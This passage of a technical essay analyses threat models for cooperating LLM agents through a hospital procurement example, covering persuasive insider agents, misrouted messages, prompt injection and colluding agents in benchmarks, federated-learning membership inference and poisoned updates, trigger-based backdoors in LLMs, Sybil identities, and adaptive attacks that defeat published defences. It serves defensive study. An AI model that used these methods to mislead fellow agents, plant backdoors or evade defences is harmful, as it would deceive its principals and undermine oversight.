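The attack in the positions game still worked when Ju and colleagues raised the number of honest agents to eight and the number of rounds to 50, even though one insider among nine agents is within the classical limit of two. The insider's position in the network mattered more. The attack worked best when the insider could write to every honest agent, and less well when it could write to two. It failed when the insider could reach only one agent, either from the end of a chain or from the edge of a star with a stubborn agent at its centre.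 If the hospitals' coordinator forwards every message to everyone, each hospital is in the position that favours an insider most.

### Filters against a persuasive insider

Several researchers have adapted Byzantine defences to LLM agents by controlling which messages an agent reads. Ju and colleagues tried three such defences. The first adapts the method of discarding extremes. In the positions game, each honest agent ignored the highest and lowest positions it received. In the debate, it ignored the dissenting agent whose answer had the least support.

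The second, from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), hides from each agent any agents less confident than itself. The tested version measured confidence from the probabilities a model gave its own words, so an agent could not simply claim to be confident. It also left out the original method's final step, which picks the answer with the highest average confidence.

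The third comes from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026). A model scores each reply, and the reader drops the lowest-scoring one if it scores below the reader's own reply.

Ju and colleagues also used recorded attacks to train the honest agents to give the same answers they would have given without an attack. The table shows the results with the trained insider present.

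| Defence | Agreement in the positions game | Accuracy in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 25.4% |
| Ignore extreme or poorly supported replies | 23.3% | 46.1% |
| Ignore less confident agents | 13.8% | 32.3% |
| Ignore the lowest-scoring reply | 13.7% | 36.8% |
| Train honest agents on recorded attacks | not tested | 68.8% |
| No attack and no defence, for comparison | 45.8% | 68.9% |

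Discarding extreme positions worked against a crude insider that declared random positions. It raised agreement from 30.4% to 66.1%, higher than with no attack. It helped much less against the trained insider, which could take a moderate position and argue from that position. The classical guarantee didn't apply, because honest agents did not have to average the remaining positions and could choose their own after reading the remaining messages.

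Training the honest agents almost eliminated the attack's effect. It also raised accuracy against the strongest earlier persuader from 42.8% to 68.1%, and the trained agents were slightly more accurate than the untrained ones when there was no attack. However, Ju and colleagues did not let the insider adapt to any of the defences. An attacker that could practise against the trained agents might recover some of its advantage.

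### When nobody takes a vote

A hospital can also mislead the group without trying to win a vote, because agents often rely on one member for a particular fact or task. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured how well a member can do this with only its normal privileges. The attacker controlled one agent with valid credentials and could change only what its role let it publish, such as its description of its own services or the results it returned. It could not forge credentials, alter another agent's instructions or work with an accomplice.

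In one scenario, a coordinator needs to know whether someone has approved a payment. The attacker changes its own description so that the coordinator chooses it to provide that information. The agent that prepares payments may then believe the attacker or check the records itself.

Liu and colleagues built 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The tasks in each pair differed only in the attacker's change. Each pair used A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) or the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which let agents find each other and exchange work. Liu and colleagues ran every pair with three models and measured how often the change had its immediate effect, such as the choice of the wrong service, and how often that effect led to harm in the finished task.

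| Attacker's change | System | Immediate effect | Harm, once the change took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned content claims authority it lacks | ANP | 89.1–97.3% | 7.1–19.4% |
| Message goes to the wrong agent | ANP | 56.7–66.7% | 92.7–100% |
| Message goes to the wrong agent | BCS | 48.3–66.7% | 100% |
| Message goes to the wrong agent | A2A | 96.9–99.8% | 72.5–75.0% |

Each range covers the three models. On ANP, agents nearly always accepted the misleading content at first, but later agents usually asked for evidence or checked the facts. Changes to a message's route took effect less often, but later agents rarely corrected them. A test that measured only the immediate effect would rank these two attacks in the wrong order. The harm was simulated, and the same model ran the agents and judged the harm, so it could make the same mistakes in both roles.

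Signatures would not stop this attacker, because it sends its own messages under its own name. Liu and colleagues separate two conditions for using a message x to justify an action a:

Authorised(x, a) = Valid(x) ∧ Allowed(x, a)

A signature helps show that a message is valid, but the roles the group assigned determine whether the sender may decide the matter. If hospital C's agent claims to keep the group's safety records and the others consult it, it can give them a false answer with a valid signature. The Byzantine bound doesn't apply because the group asked only one member.

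Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether a message has the authority for its proposed use, and passes any restrictions on to later agents. On 195 pairs of finance tasks with one model, the guard lowered the average rate of immediate effects from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of these effects that led to harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. The share of pairs in which both tasks finished also fell, from about 99.8% to 95.1%, and to 76.7% for one kind of attack on BCS. On ANP, the guard halved the number of misdirected messages, but all the remaining ones still caused harm.

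It was hard to identify the culprit from the systems' own logs. Liu and colleagues scored a model's accusations on a scale where 100% means it named every culprit and nobody else. It scored 29.7% from the ordinary logs, and 0% on ANP. With records that linked each message to the agent that used it and to the result, it scored 95.5%. The hospitals would need such records to expel a member on good evidence, and the deterrence in Aumann and Lindell's covert model depends on being able to expel members this way.

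### Comparing members with outsiders

The benchmark *TAMAS* includes attackers in several positions. Each of its systems has four agents with different jobs, in education, law, healthcare, finance or news. The agents follow a central planner, take turns in a fixed order, or choose who goes next. *TAMAS* tests ten models, which are now old, on 50 cases of each attack. The table gives the share of attacks that fully succeeded, averaged over the per-model results.

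| Attacker | Central planner | Fixed turns | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| User adds a harmful instruction | 81.8% | 78.6% | 67.6% |
| User claims to speak for someone in authority | 78.2% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Tool output contains a planted instruction | 27.4% | 56.4% | 51.8% |
| One compromised agent gives false or useless output | 43.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Two agents collude, and both complete their part | 4.2% | 13.0% | 2.8% |
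| Two agents collude, and at least one completes its part | 21.6% | 34.2% | 22.2% |
| Two agents contradict each other | 9.8% | 23.2% | 14.4% |

Users were more successful attackers than compromised members, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The user who added a harmful instruction also gave the agents extra tools for carrying it out, which an ordinary user could not do. The attackers had different goals too. The compromised agent had to mislead the others or make the task fail, while the user had to get an agent to use a particular tool. No way of organising the agents was safest against every attacker. The central planner halved the success of planted instructions, but it did not help against a user's harmful instruction.

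The low score for collusion counts only cases in which both attackers complete their part, so it doesn't show that two attackers are weaker than one. The rate is much higher if only one has to succeed. *TAMAS* gives a range of 2% to 16% for colluding agents in its text, but its per-model results run from 0% to 34%. Evidence on several insiders is scarce elsewhere, because Sun, Ju and their colleagues tested one insider at a time and Liu and colleagues excluded collusion.

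*TAMAS* uses "Byzantine" for an agent that disrupts the work with inconsistent or nonsensical output. In the classical sense, a Byzantine member may do anything, including lying plausibly and choosing when to attack. A system could resist the kind of agent *TAMAS* describes and still fail against a Byzantine member in the classical sense.

The designers also tried an agent that used only persuasion, and it failed in every test. They suggest that current agents resist persuasion fairly well, but the success of Ju and colleagues' trained insider is strong evidence against this. The two attackers differed in preparation and goals. Persuading an agent to accept a wrong exam answer may be much easier than persuading it to do something plainly harmful.

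Most agents in *TAMAS* also do work that no other agent repeats. If the agent that drafts contracts is dishonest, the legal researcher can't outvote it. Byzantine methods protect a task by having several members do it and comparing the results. Seven hospitals can use these methods to agree on a ceiling, because each can propose one, but they can't use them to check a delivery schedule that only hospital D has seen.

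### Whether Byzantine results apply to language agents

The impossibility result applies to LLM agents because it covers any programs that exchange unsigned messages, however intelligent they are. Even programs that make random choices can't make success nearly certain. If three of seven hospitals lie, using a more capable model won't let the group guarantee agreement.

Zheng and colleagues report that LLM agents often exceeded the classical bound, and withstood up to six malicious members out of seven on school mathematics problems. This does not contradict the theorem, under which some strategy will defeat any method when there are too many liars, because an experiment tries only a few strategies. Agents can also check arithmetic, while the generals had no way to work out the right order for themselves. With six liars out of seven, the one honest agent has no other honest agent to agree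 with, so the result is better evidence that an honest agent can stick to a correct answer than that a group can reach agreement. The confidence filter from the same work did little against the trained insider of Ju and colleagues.

Chu argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to LLM agents at all, because the guarantees assume that agents behave predictably and verifiably and that the number of traitors is fixed and known. LLM agents, according to Chu, are random and opaque, may turn bad gradually, and can infect each other.

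The first part of this argument is too strong. Byzantine methods allow traitors to behave in any way, including randomly or by changing gradually. They require only a limit on the number of traitors and predictable behavior from the honest members, who must follow the agreed steps. Chu's point about infection is more serious, because a dishonest agent that takes over others can push the number of traitors past any limit. Persuasion has a similar effect on a single decision without taking over any agents.

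An honest agent may also be wrong. Lee and colleagues distinguish faulty agents from adversarial ones, but the classical count treats both as traitors, so unreliable honest agents count toward f. Yang and colleagues add that members who share a model or a source may agree without providing independent evidence. Such correlated failures affect how a designer can justify f.

The guarantees are most useful when ordinary programs do the steps they cover. Each hospital's agent could write down a proposed ceiling before it reads the others' messages. Ordinary programs could then sign the seven numbers, check that everyone holds the same list and take the median. With at most three liars, the result would fall within the range of the honest proposals, and no argument could change it, because the agents would have made their proposals before any discussion.

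The hospitals would lose whatever they might have learned from each other. They could hold the discussion afterwards, let agents revise their numbers, and keep the original list for comparison. If the median moved from €950 to €1,100 after one hospital spoke, the others should check that hospital's claims before accepting the new figure.

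## When the attacker contributes to training

The limits on liars in a group assume that a dishonest hospital controls only its own agent and that the other six agents work as their owners intend. But all seven agents run on one model, and every hospital helps to train it. A hospital that corrupts the model during training can change how the other six agents behave before anyone sends a message. A curious hospital can also learn something about its neighbours' records, because the shared model keeps traces of them.

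### What a contributor sends and receives

A model consists of numbers called weights. To train it, a computer runs it on a record, measures how wrong the answer is (the loss), and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly on its own. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this with small random samples of records is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

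Federated learning lets several parties train this way without pooling their records. In its most common form, federated averaging, one round of the hospitals' training has four steps:

1. The aggregation server sends the current weights, W, to each hospital.
2. Hospital i trains the model on its own records, which turns W into its own version, Wᵢ.
3. The hospital sends Wᵢ to the server.
4. The server averages the seven versions, weight by weight: new W = (W₁ + … + W₇) / 7.

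The next round starts from the new W. The server receives seven separate versions in every round, while a hospital receives only the average. A hospital can multiply the average by seven and subtract its own version, which leaves the sum of the other six. With only two hospitals, the same method would give the other hospital's version exactly.

Federated learning is one of four arrangements that Ma and colleagues distinguish by what each party shares: its data, a model trained on the data, knowledge extracted from it, or only results. They point out that a model update can't contain more information than the records behind it. It can contain just as much, for example when the model is very small.

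Suppose the model predicts the cost of a purchase, in thousands of euros, as w × (number of pumps) + b, with w = 1 and b = 0. Hospital A trains on one record, a purchase of 40 pumps for 36 thousand euros. The model predicts 40, so its error is 4. If the loss is the square of the error, the gradient is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320 for w and 2 × 4 = 8 for b. The server can calculate both gradients because it knows the weights it sent, the weights it got back and the size of the training step. It divides 320 by 8 to get the number of pumps, 40. It then halves 8 to get the error, 4, and subtracts that from the prediction of 40 to get the price, 36 thousand euros.

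If hospital A also trains on a purchase of 10 pumps for 12 thousand euros, where the error is −2, the gradients of the two purchases add up to 280 and 4. Dividing 280 by 4 gives 70, which matches neither purchase. The server has two equations for four unknown numbers, so mixing records protects them. Individual records are even harder for a fellow hospital to recover, because it sees the sum of six hospitals' updates.

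### Was this record in the training data?

An attacker that can't reconstruct a record may still be able to tell whether a record it already holds was in somebody's training data. Researchers call this membership inference. If the records describe patients, a correct guess may reveal that a particular person was treated at one of the hospitals. If they describe purchases, it may confirm a rumour about what a neighbour paid.

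*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) measured how well a contributor and an aggregator can tell whether a record was in the training data. The attack relies on a side effect of SGD. Training lowers the loss on the training records and pushes their gradients towards zero, while the gradients on unseen records tend to stay larger. Because the model has millions of weights and far fewer training records, the gradients for the two kinds of record can't be similar in every weight.

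Nasr and colleagues had four parties train a model together by federated averaging on each of three datasets: CIFAR100 (small pictures in 100 categories), Texas100 (hospital discharge records) and Purchase100 (shopping records). The attacker kept five versions of the model from different points in training. For each record it tested, it calculated the outputs, loss and gradients under all five versions, and a second neural network used these to guess whether the record was a member of the training data. The attacker trained that network on records it already knew to be members, amounting to half of a party's training data. Half the test records were members, so blind guessing would be right 50% of the time.

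A passive attacker stopped there. An active contributor also interfered with the training, in the machine-learning sense of "active" that Mazzone and colleagues separated from the cryptographic one. Before uploading its weights, it moved them in the direction that raises the loss on a record x:

W ← W + γ × (gradient of the loss on x)

where γ sets the size of the push. The server averages this into the shared model, which now does badly on x. If another party has x among its records, its next round of training will correct the error sharply, because SGD reacts most to records with a large loss. If nobody has x, no training step aims at that error, and the loss stays high. The attacker repeats the push every round, and the gap between members and non-members widens.

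An active aggregator can push up the loss in the same way. Unlike a contributor, it can also isolate one party by leaving the others' updates out of the model it sends back. The isolated party is then effectively training alone, and its model remembers more of its records. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

| Attacker | CIFAR100, AlexNet | CIFAR100, DenseNet | Texas100 | Purchase100 |
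|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor, passive | 73.1% | 72.2% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Contributor raises loss | 76.3% | 76.7% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Aggregator, passive | 85.1% | 79.2% | 66.4% | 72.4% |
| Aggregator raises loss | 88.2% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 75.4% |
| Aggregator isolates a party | 89.0% | 84.3% | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| Aggregator does both | 92.1% | 87.3% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

In three of the four columns, an aggregator that follows every rule did better than a contributor that breaks them, and the two tied on Texas100. Access to the separate updates helped the attacker at least as much as the freedom to tamper. A threat model that focuses on malicious hospitals and assumes an "honest-but-curious" server may therefore underestimate the more dangerous party. The aggregator also learns more from a correct guess, because it attacks each party separately and can tell whose record it was, whereas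 the contributor learns only that one of the other three parties has it.

### How far to trust these figures

Nasr and colleagues tested the active attacks on 100 members and 100 non-members, and a score measured on 200 records can easily vary by three points by chance. The 2.5-point gap between the passive aggregator and the active contributor on DenseNet therefore means little by itself. The contributor's gain from raising the loss is more convincing because it is between 3.2 and 4.5 points in every column.

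The paper also reports inconsistent figures. A separate table on the number of participants gives the passive contributor 76.7% for AlexNet with four parties, compared with 73.1% above. For an attacker who sees only the outputs of a finished DenseNet, the introduction gives 54.5% and a later table gives 67.7%. The second discrepancy matters more for an attacker model, because an attacker with access to the weights scored 74.3% on that network. Seeing the weights therefore adds either about 7 or about 20 percentage points, depending on which figure is right.

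Several conditions affect how much of this would carry over to the hospitals:

- **Number of parties.** The passive contributor's accuracy on AlexNet fell from 89.0% with two parties to 67.2% with five. With seven it would probably be lower still.
- **Shared records.** CIFAR100 was too small to divide, so the parties' training sets overlapped, which they didn't for the other two collections. The Texas100 test is closest to the hospitals' situation, and its scores are the lowest.
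- **Stage of training.** An aggregator that watched only the first 25 passes through the data scored 57.4%, while one that watched from the 100th to the 300th scored 85.1%. The model picks up general patterns first and individual oddities later.
- **What the attacker knows beforehand.** Knowing half of a party's records is a generous assumption. But when Nasr and colleagues attacked finished AlexNet models without any known members, accuracy was 75.0%, almost the same as with them (75.1%). They didn't repeat this comparison for federated training.

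A model that does well on new data may still leak which examples it was trained on. DenseNet classified 82% of unseen images correctly, compared with 73% for a smaller network called ResNet, but it exposed its training members more often (74.3% against 64.3%). Nasr and colleagues attribute this to DenseNet's greater capacity. DenseNet has about 25.6 million weights and ResNet has 1.7 million, while the model behind an LLM agent has billions.

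The hospitals can reduce the aggregator's advantage. If they mask their updates as they did their budgets, the server learns only the sum. They can also detect isolation by comparing short fingerprints of the models they received, because an isolated hospital's model differs from the others. This comparison would not detect a server that raises the loss in the one model it sends to every hospital.

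### What later work has confirmed and weakened

Membership inference has remained effective. *United We Defend* (2026) evaluates defences against attacks that follow a record through the rounds of training, much as Nasr and colleagues did, but with less preparation. One attack, FTA, trains no attack model and measures how steeply the loss or the model's confidence changes from round to round. Another, FedMIA, uses all the other parties' updates to estimate what to expect from a model that has never trained on the record, then checks whether the target's update differs.

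A server is unlikely to notice a passive contributor, who sends exactly the updates the protocol requires. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) adds that active attackers deviate from it but can tune their updates to stay within what a server tolerates.

Reconstructing the records themselves has turned out to be much harder than early demonstrations suggested. The standard attack, gradient inversion, starts from a random guess x and adjusts it until its gradient resembles the one the server received:

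minimise over x: distance(gradient on x, gradient on the true record)

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested whether an aggregator that follows the rules could reconstruct training images from gradients. They made the task easy by giving it the gradient of a single image and the image's correct label. Of five modern image-recognition models, only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable picture. The other four yielded noise or vague colours. Three networks that locate objects in photographs also resisted the attack under normal training.

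Valadi and colleagues first strengthened the attack, because a weak one would have produced the same failures. Some networks keep running averages of their internal signals and send them to the server with the weights. Each returned average is nine parts the value that the server sent and one part the value computed from the party's own data. The server can recover the party's value by multiplying the returned average by ten and subtracting nine times the value it sent. The strengthened attack worked on one version of an 18-layer network, but not on another that differed only in the order of operations inside each block. Whether the images leaked therefore depended on small design choices that attacker models would not normally include.

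Valadi and colleagues report that three recent reviews also found gradient inversion to be much more limited in realistic settings. Their conclusion covers images, passive servers, and attackers without a generator trained on similar data. They cite earlier work in which an attacker with that kind of extra knowledge recovered full-size images. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that handle large batches, combine several rounds, or extract text from the gradients of language models. The hospitals fine-tune a language model on purchasing records, so the reassuring results on images don't show whether an attacker could recover those records.

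Regulators have had to decide on similarly incomplete evidence. Valadi and colleagues describe a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the providers didn't extend the project. The Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided somebody assesses the specific risks.

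One response is to encrypt part of the model, and which part depends on the attacker's goal. Mazzone and colleagues found that membership inference relies mostly on a network's later layers, while reconstruction needs the early ones. Encrypting only the layers one attack uses would leave the other attack mostly intact. They deliberately trained on small datasets to make their models leak, so the large reductions in leakage they report are relative to unusually leaky models. Their scheme needs every party present to decrypt, so one absent hospital could halt training.

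### Changing the model instead of reading it

A contributor can also try to change what the model does, which is called poisoning. It can poison its data, by following the training procedure on invented records, or poison its update, by sending any weights it chooses. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) distinguishes poisoning that damages the model from poisoning that helps with membership inference. A contributor that raises the loss on a record is doing the second kind, and wants the model to stay good enough that the others keep using it.

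Plain averaging offers no protection against a poisoned update. Suppose in one round the six honest hospitals send updates that would raise one weight by 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, for a total of 6 and an average of 1.0. The seventh wants to raise the weight by 3, so it sends 7 × 3 − 6 = 15. The average of all seven updates is then exactly 3.

For each weight, the server can discard extreme values, as the hospitals did with their price ceilings. If it drops the highest and lowest of the seven values, the remaining five average 1.08. The attacker gets the same result by sending 15 or 1.4, so exaggerating no longer helps. The attacker has still moved the weight by 0.08 and can do so again next round. The honest hospitals' training will counteract any shift that makes the model worse on their own records, but it does much less to resist a change that affects only inputs their records don't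 contain.

The rule has the same drawbacks here as for the price ceilings. If a children's hospital buys unusual pumps, the server may repeatedly discard information the model could learn only from that hospital. Hospitals that mask their updates to hide them from a curious server also lose this defence against a dishonest contributor, unless they use a secure protocol that does the discarding.

### How many contributors can an attacker control?

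Researchers disagree about how serious poisoning is in practice, largely because they disagree about what attackers can realistically do. In *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) warn that a single malicious party can have a huge effect on the system. Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues re-tested well-known poisoning attacks under realistic training conditions. According to Valadi and colleagues, several attacks that earlier papers had rated highly effective had much less impact in these tests.

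Both may be right about different systems, because the same percentage of malicious contributors can take much more work to reach in one system than in another. In a group of seven hospitals, one dishonest member is 14% of the contributors, and an attacker could plausibly take over one hospital's computers. When a company trains a keyboard model on a million phones, 14% would be 140,000 phones. An experiment in which a tenth of the contributors are malicious is therefore a fair test for the hospitals but a very pessimistic one for the phones.

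If the hospitals fine-tune a large language model, another company has already trained it on a vast amount of text, much of it from public websites that anyone can write on. In earlier studies of poisoning at this stage, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, bigger models are safer, because they are trained on more text and 0.1% of it is more than an attacker could plausibly plant.

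Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption. Their attacker could alter a fixed number of training documents and wanted to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The team also varied the amount of clean text in some settings and ran each setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

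The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 13-billion-weight model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that, through Wikipedia alone, an attacker could poison about 0.27% of a typical training collection, well over a thousand times that share.

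The same pattern held for a different backdoor, which made an existing model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples, but changed little when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still behaved normally when the trigger was absent or slightly wrong, so ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor.

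These results have limits that matter for a threat model. The largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small by today's standards, and the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for much larger models. The backdoors were simple, and a more complicated behaviour, such as favouring one pump maker in a negotiation, might take more documents. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned documents had been mixed into the training data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

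They also did not test federated training, where the server dilutes each hospital's update with six others. One of their observations suggests that this dilution may help less than one would hope. When they put more poisoned examples in each training step, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of successive steps. A dishonest hospital takes part in every round, so it could supply a little poison each time.

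For this kind of attack, an author should state how many documents or records the attacker can plant, as well as what share of contributors it controls. Even a limit of 0.1% of the training data would allow an attacker to plant more than 600 times the text that was enough for the attack to work on the 13-billion-weight model.

### Who can tamper before the agents run

Others besides the hospitals and the people who write web pages could tamper with the model. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists eight roles between raw data and a working service. The last column of the table applies the list to the pump purchase.

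| Role | What a dishonest holder could do | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | add poisoned records | each hospital; authors of web pages the original model learned from |
| Data provider, who prepares training and test sets | add poisoned records | whoever cleans the purchasing records |
| Code provider | hide malicious code in the training software | makers of the software libraries |
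| Model provider | supply a model with a backdoor already in it | the company that built the original model |
| Model trainer | change the training settings | each hospital, for its own share; the aggregation server |
| Model owner | alter the finished model | the seven hospitals together |
| Service provider | deploy an altered model, or infer training data from it | whoever hosts the model |
| Client | infer training data, or copy the model's abilities through queries | anyone who can question an agent |

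Duddu and colleagues name the first five as possible poisoners. They leave out the model owner and the service provider, although they say elsewhere that either could tamper with the finished model. That is reasonable if poisoning means corrupting the training, but a bad model can harm a hospital that uses it whichever stage it was corrupted at. The data provider deserves more suspicion than its place in the list suggests, because it prepares both the training set and the test set and could leave out of the test set any example that would reveal the problem.

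The aggregation server has no role of its own among the eight, and fits only loosely under "model trainer". Shen and colleagues give aggregators a separate class, beside participants who upload altered weights and spectators who only watch. But their classes mix position with behaviour, so an aggregator that reads the updates and changes nothing would count as a spectator, in the same class as an attacker who sees far less. The experiment by Nasr and colleagues shows that those two can have very different chances of success.

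### After the contributor has gone

A training contributor acts before the discussion begins, so it may no longer be a member when the damage appears. If a hospital leaves the group after the March training, rules for members will not constrain it in May.

A backdoor can also affect more agents than a dishonest participant can. The classical limit of two liars among seven hospitals assumes that one hospital's failure leaves the other agents sound. If a backdoor sits in the shared model, all seven agents have it. Any input that contains the trigger and reaches all of them can make them fail together, and a vote among them then offers no protection. The trigger could arrive in a supplier's catalogue, so the person who planted the backdoor needs only an accomplice who writes product descriptions, not access to the running system. Running a different model at each hospital would limit the damage,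 but federated averaging requires the same model everywhere, because the server can't average weights that have different meanings.

Expelling the attacker doesn't repair the model. The hospitals would have to return to a version from before it joined and train again without its updates, so they need to keep old versions and a record of who contributed to each round. If the backdoor came with the original model, they have no clean version to return to. They could continue training on data they trust, which may weaken the backdoor, but without knowing the trigger they couldn't easily confirm that this had worked.

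An expelled hospital that only wanted information keeps everything it has already collected, including every version of the model that the server sent it. It can go on testing records against those versions for years, using any better attacks that appear in the meantime.

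## Setting the attacker's power: numbers, knowledge, computing and timing

A hospital that studies old versions of the shared model for years and one that stops after an afternoon hold the same position but differ in power. An attacker's power covers how many members it controls, what it knows, how much it can compute and when it may choose its targets. Assuming a more powerful attacker gives a guarantee that covers more attackers, but that guarantee is harder to achieve, and beyond some point no design can achieve it.

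### Where f comes from

Byzantine results take f, the number of members the attacker controls, as given. Designers often choose f by working backwards from what their method can withstand. With unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members, so seven hospitals can withstand two liars and the threat model assumes two. That choice doesn't account for how likely a third liar is.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each hospital's agent, and success at one hospital makes no difference at the others. The chance of exactly k compromised agents is

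P(k) = C(7, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k hospitals out of seven. The chance is 47.8% for no compromised agents, 37.2% for one and 12.4% for two. The remaining 2.6% is the chance of three or more, where the guarantee stops holding.

But all seven hospitals run the same model. If the 10% is the chance that this model has a flaw the attacker can exploit, all seven agents are compromised together with probability 10%, and a method that tolerates two compromised agents does not help. Real systems probably lie between these two cases. The table includes a mixed case, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw and enough separate risk to bring each hospital's total to 10%.

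| Source of the risk | Chance that more members fall than the group tolerates |
|---|---|
| Seven hospitals, independent, 10% each | 2.6% |
| Seven hospitals, independent, 20% each | 14.8% |
| Ten hospitals tolerating three, independent, 10% each | 1.3% |
| Seven hospitals, 10% each, half of it from a shared flaw | 5.4% |
| Any number of hospitals, 10% from one shared flaw | 10% |

Adding members helps only against independent failures. A shared model is the most obvious link between the hospitals, but they may also share an IT contractor or read the same supplier's catalogue.

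The 10% figure is invented, and a real estimate would need to specify a time period. A 10% yearly risk, spread evenly, is about 0.4% over a two-week negotiation, and the chance of three independent compromises in those two weeks is roughly two in a million. But an attacker who wants this tender will concentrate its efforts in those two weeks, and if a trick works on one hospital, it will try the same trick first on the next. Independence is therefore the weakest assumption in the calculation when the attacker is deliberate.

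### Fake identities and open membership

In 2002 John Douceur described the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the attack threatens any process that treats the number of agents as a signal. In a reputation system, for example, an agent can use three of its identities to report good experiences with a fourth.

Suppose the hospitals let new agents join the discussion freely, and one dishonest hospital registers extra ones. With one fake agent, the group has eight members and two liars, which is still within the limit. With two fakes, it has nine members and three liars, but it needs ten members to tolerate three liars. The number of dishonest identities must stay below half the number of honest ones, and there are still only six honest hospitals. The security of an open group therefore depends on how hard it is to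 register extra identities.

A limit stated as a fraction, such as "less than a third of the agents are malicious", doesn't help, because the attacker can change the total number of agents. Yang and colleagues therefore call fraction-based claims incomplete unless admission and identity rules define which agents count and how a newly started agent inherits trust.

Security researchers found more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could establish only around 17,000 people behind them, or about 88 agents per person. Many of those people may have had harmless reasons for running several agents, so the figure is weak evidence of attacks, but it is good evidence that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people.

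*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying each agent to a verified legal entity, so that every new identity has a real cost and somebody is accountable for it. Checking each agent's credentials is not enough, because a Sybil swarm can consist of many individually valid identities, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. The group also has to count each legal entity only once. This is easy for seven known hospitals, which can agree on one number per hospital, but in an open marketplace an attacker can found several companies and be counted once for each.

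Even in a closed group, an outsider can pass for a member. In some pipelines of LLM agents, the orchestrator (the program that calls the agents in turn) recognises an agent by its place in the workflow, without checking a credential. According to *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), any process that answers at that place is accepted as the agent, and the danger is greatest when the orchestrator retries a failed call. In 45 recorded runs, agents repeated failed tool calls without checking that they had reached the same endpoint. An outsider could therefore answer for one of the seven names on the hospitals' list, and that outsider would count towards f.

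### What the attacker knows

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and see either the model's probabilities for its answers or just the final text. Duddu and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and how its owner trained it but doesn't have the weights.

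In the pump purchase, every hospital is a white-box attacker, because the aggregation server sends it the weights in each round. A pump maker that questions an agent sees only text. An attacker may also know the other agents' instructions but not their weights, like the insider that Ju and colleagues trained, or have the weights but not the instructions, like a hospital. Results for one of these two attackers may not apply to the other.

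An attacker may also know a third thing, the topology. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) assumes an open network in which the attacker, like every other agent, knows neither the topology nor the internal state of the honest agents. That is reasonable for an attacker that has just joined, but it can learn the topology. In *WebWeaver*, an attacker that controls a single agent infers which agents are connected, and its accuracy stayed high as the system grew from 5 agents to 20. Most deployed systems have no more than 20 agents.

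A defender who tests only one topology may also get a misleading result. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies an attack that works only if a particular piece of the input reaches a compromised agent. The attack often succeeded in star-shaped systems even without optimisation, but chains suppressed it because the piece might never reach that agent. Optimisation raised the attack's success even in the topology least favourable to it. Test reports should give the worst result for the defender across topologies as well as the average.

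### Attackers who know the defence

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know a cipher's design, and it is harder to replace than a key if it leaks. Among the seven hospitals, the most likely attackers already know the design because they helped choose it.

Research on LLM defences has often neglected attackers who adapt to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences, some designed to resist users who want forbidden content and others to resist outsiders who plant instructions in documents. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, measured with fixed collections of known attacks or with generic automated ones. The re-test used attacks designed for each defence, including automated searches that used feedback from the defended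 system and attacks from a competition with over 500 participants. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

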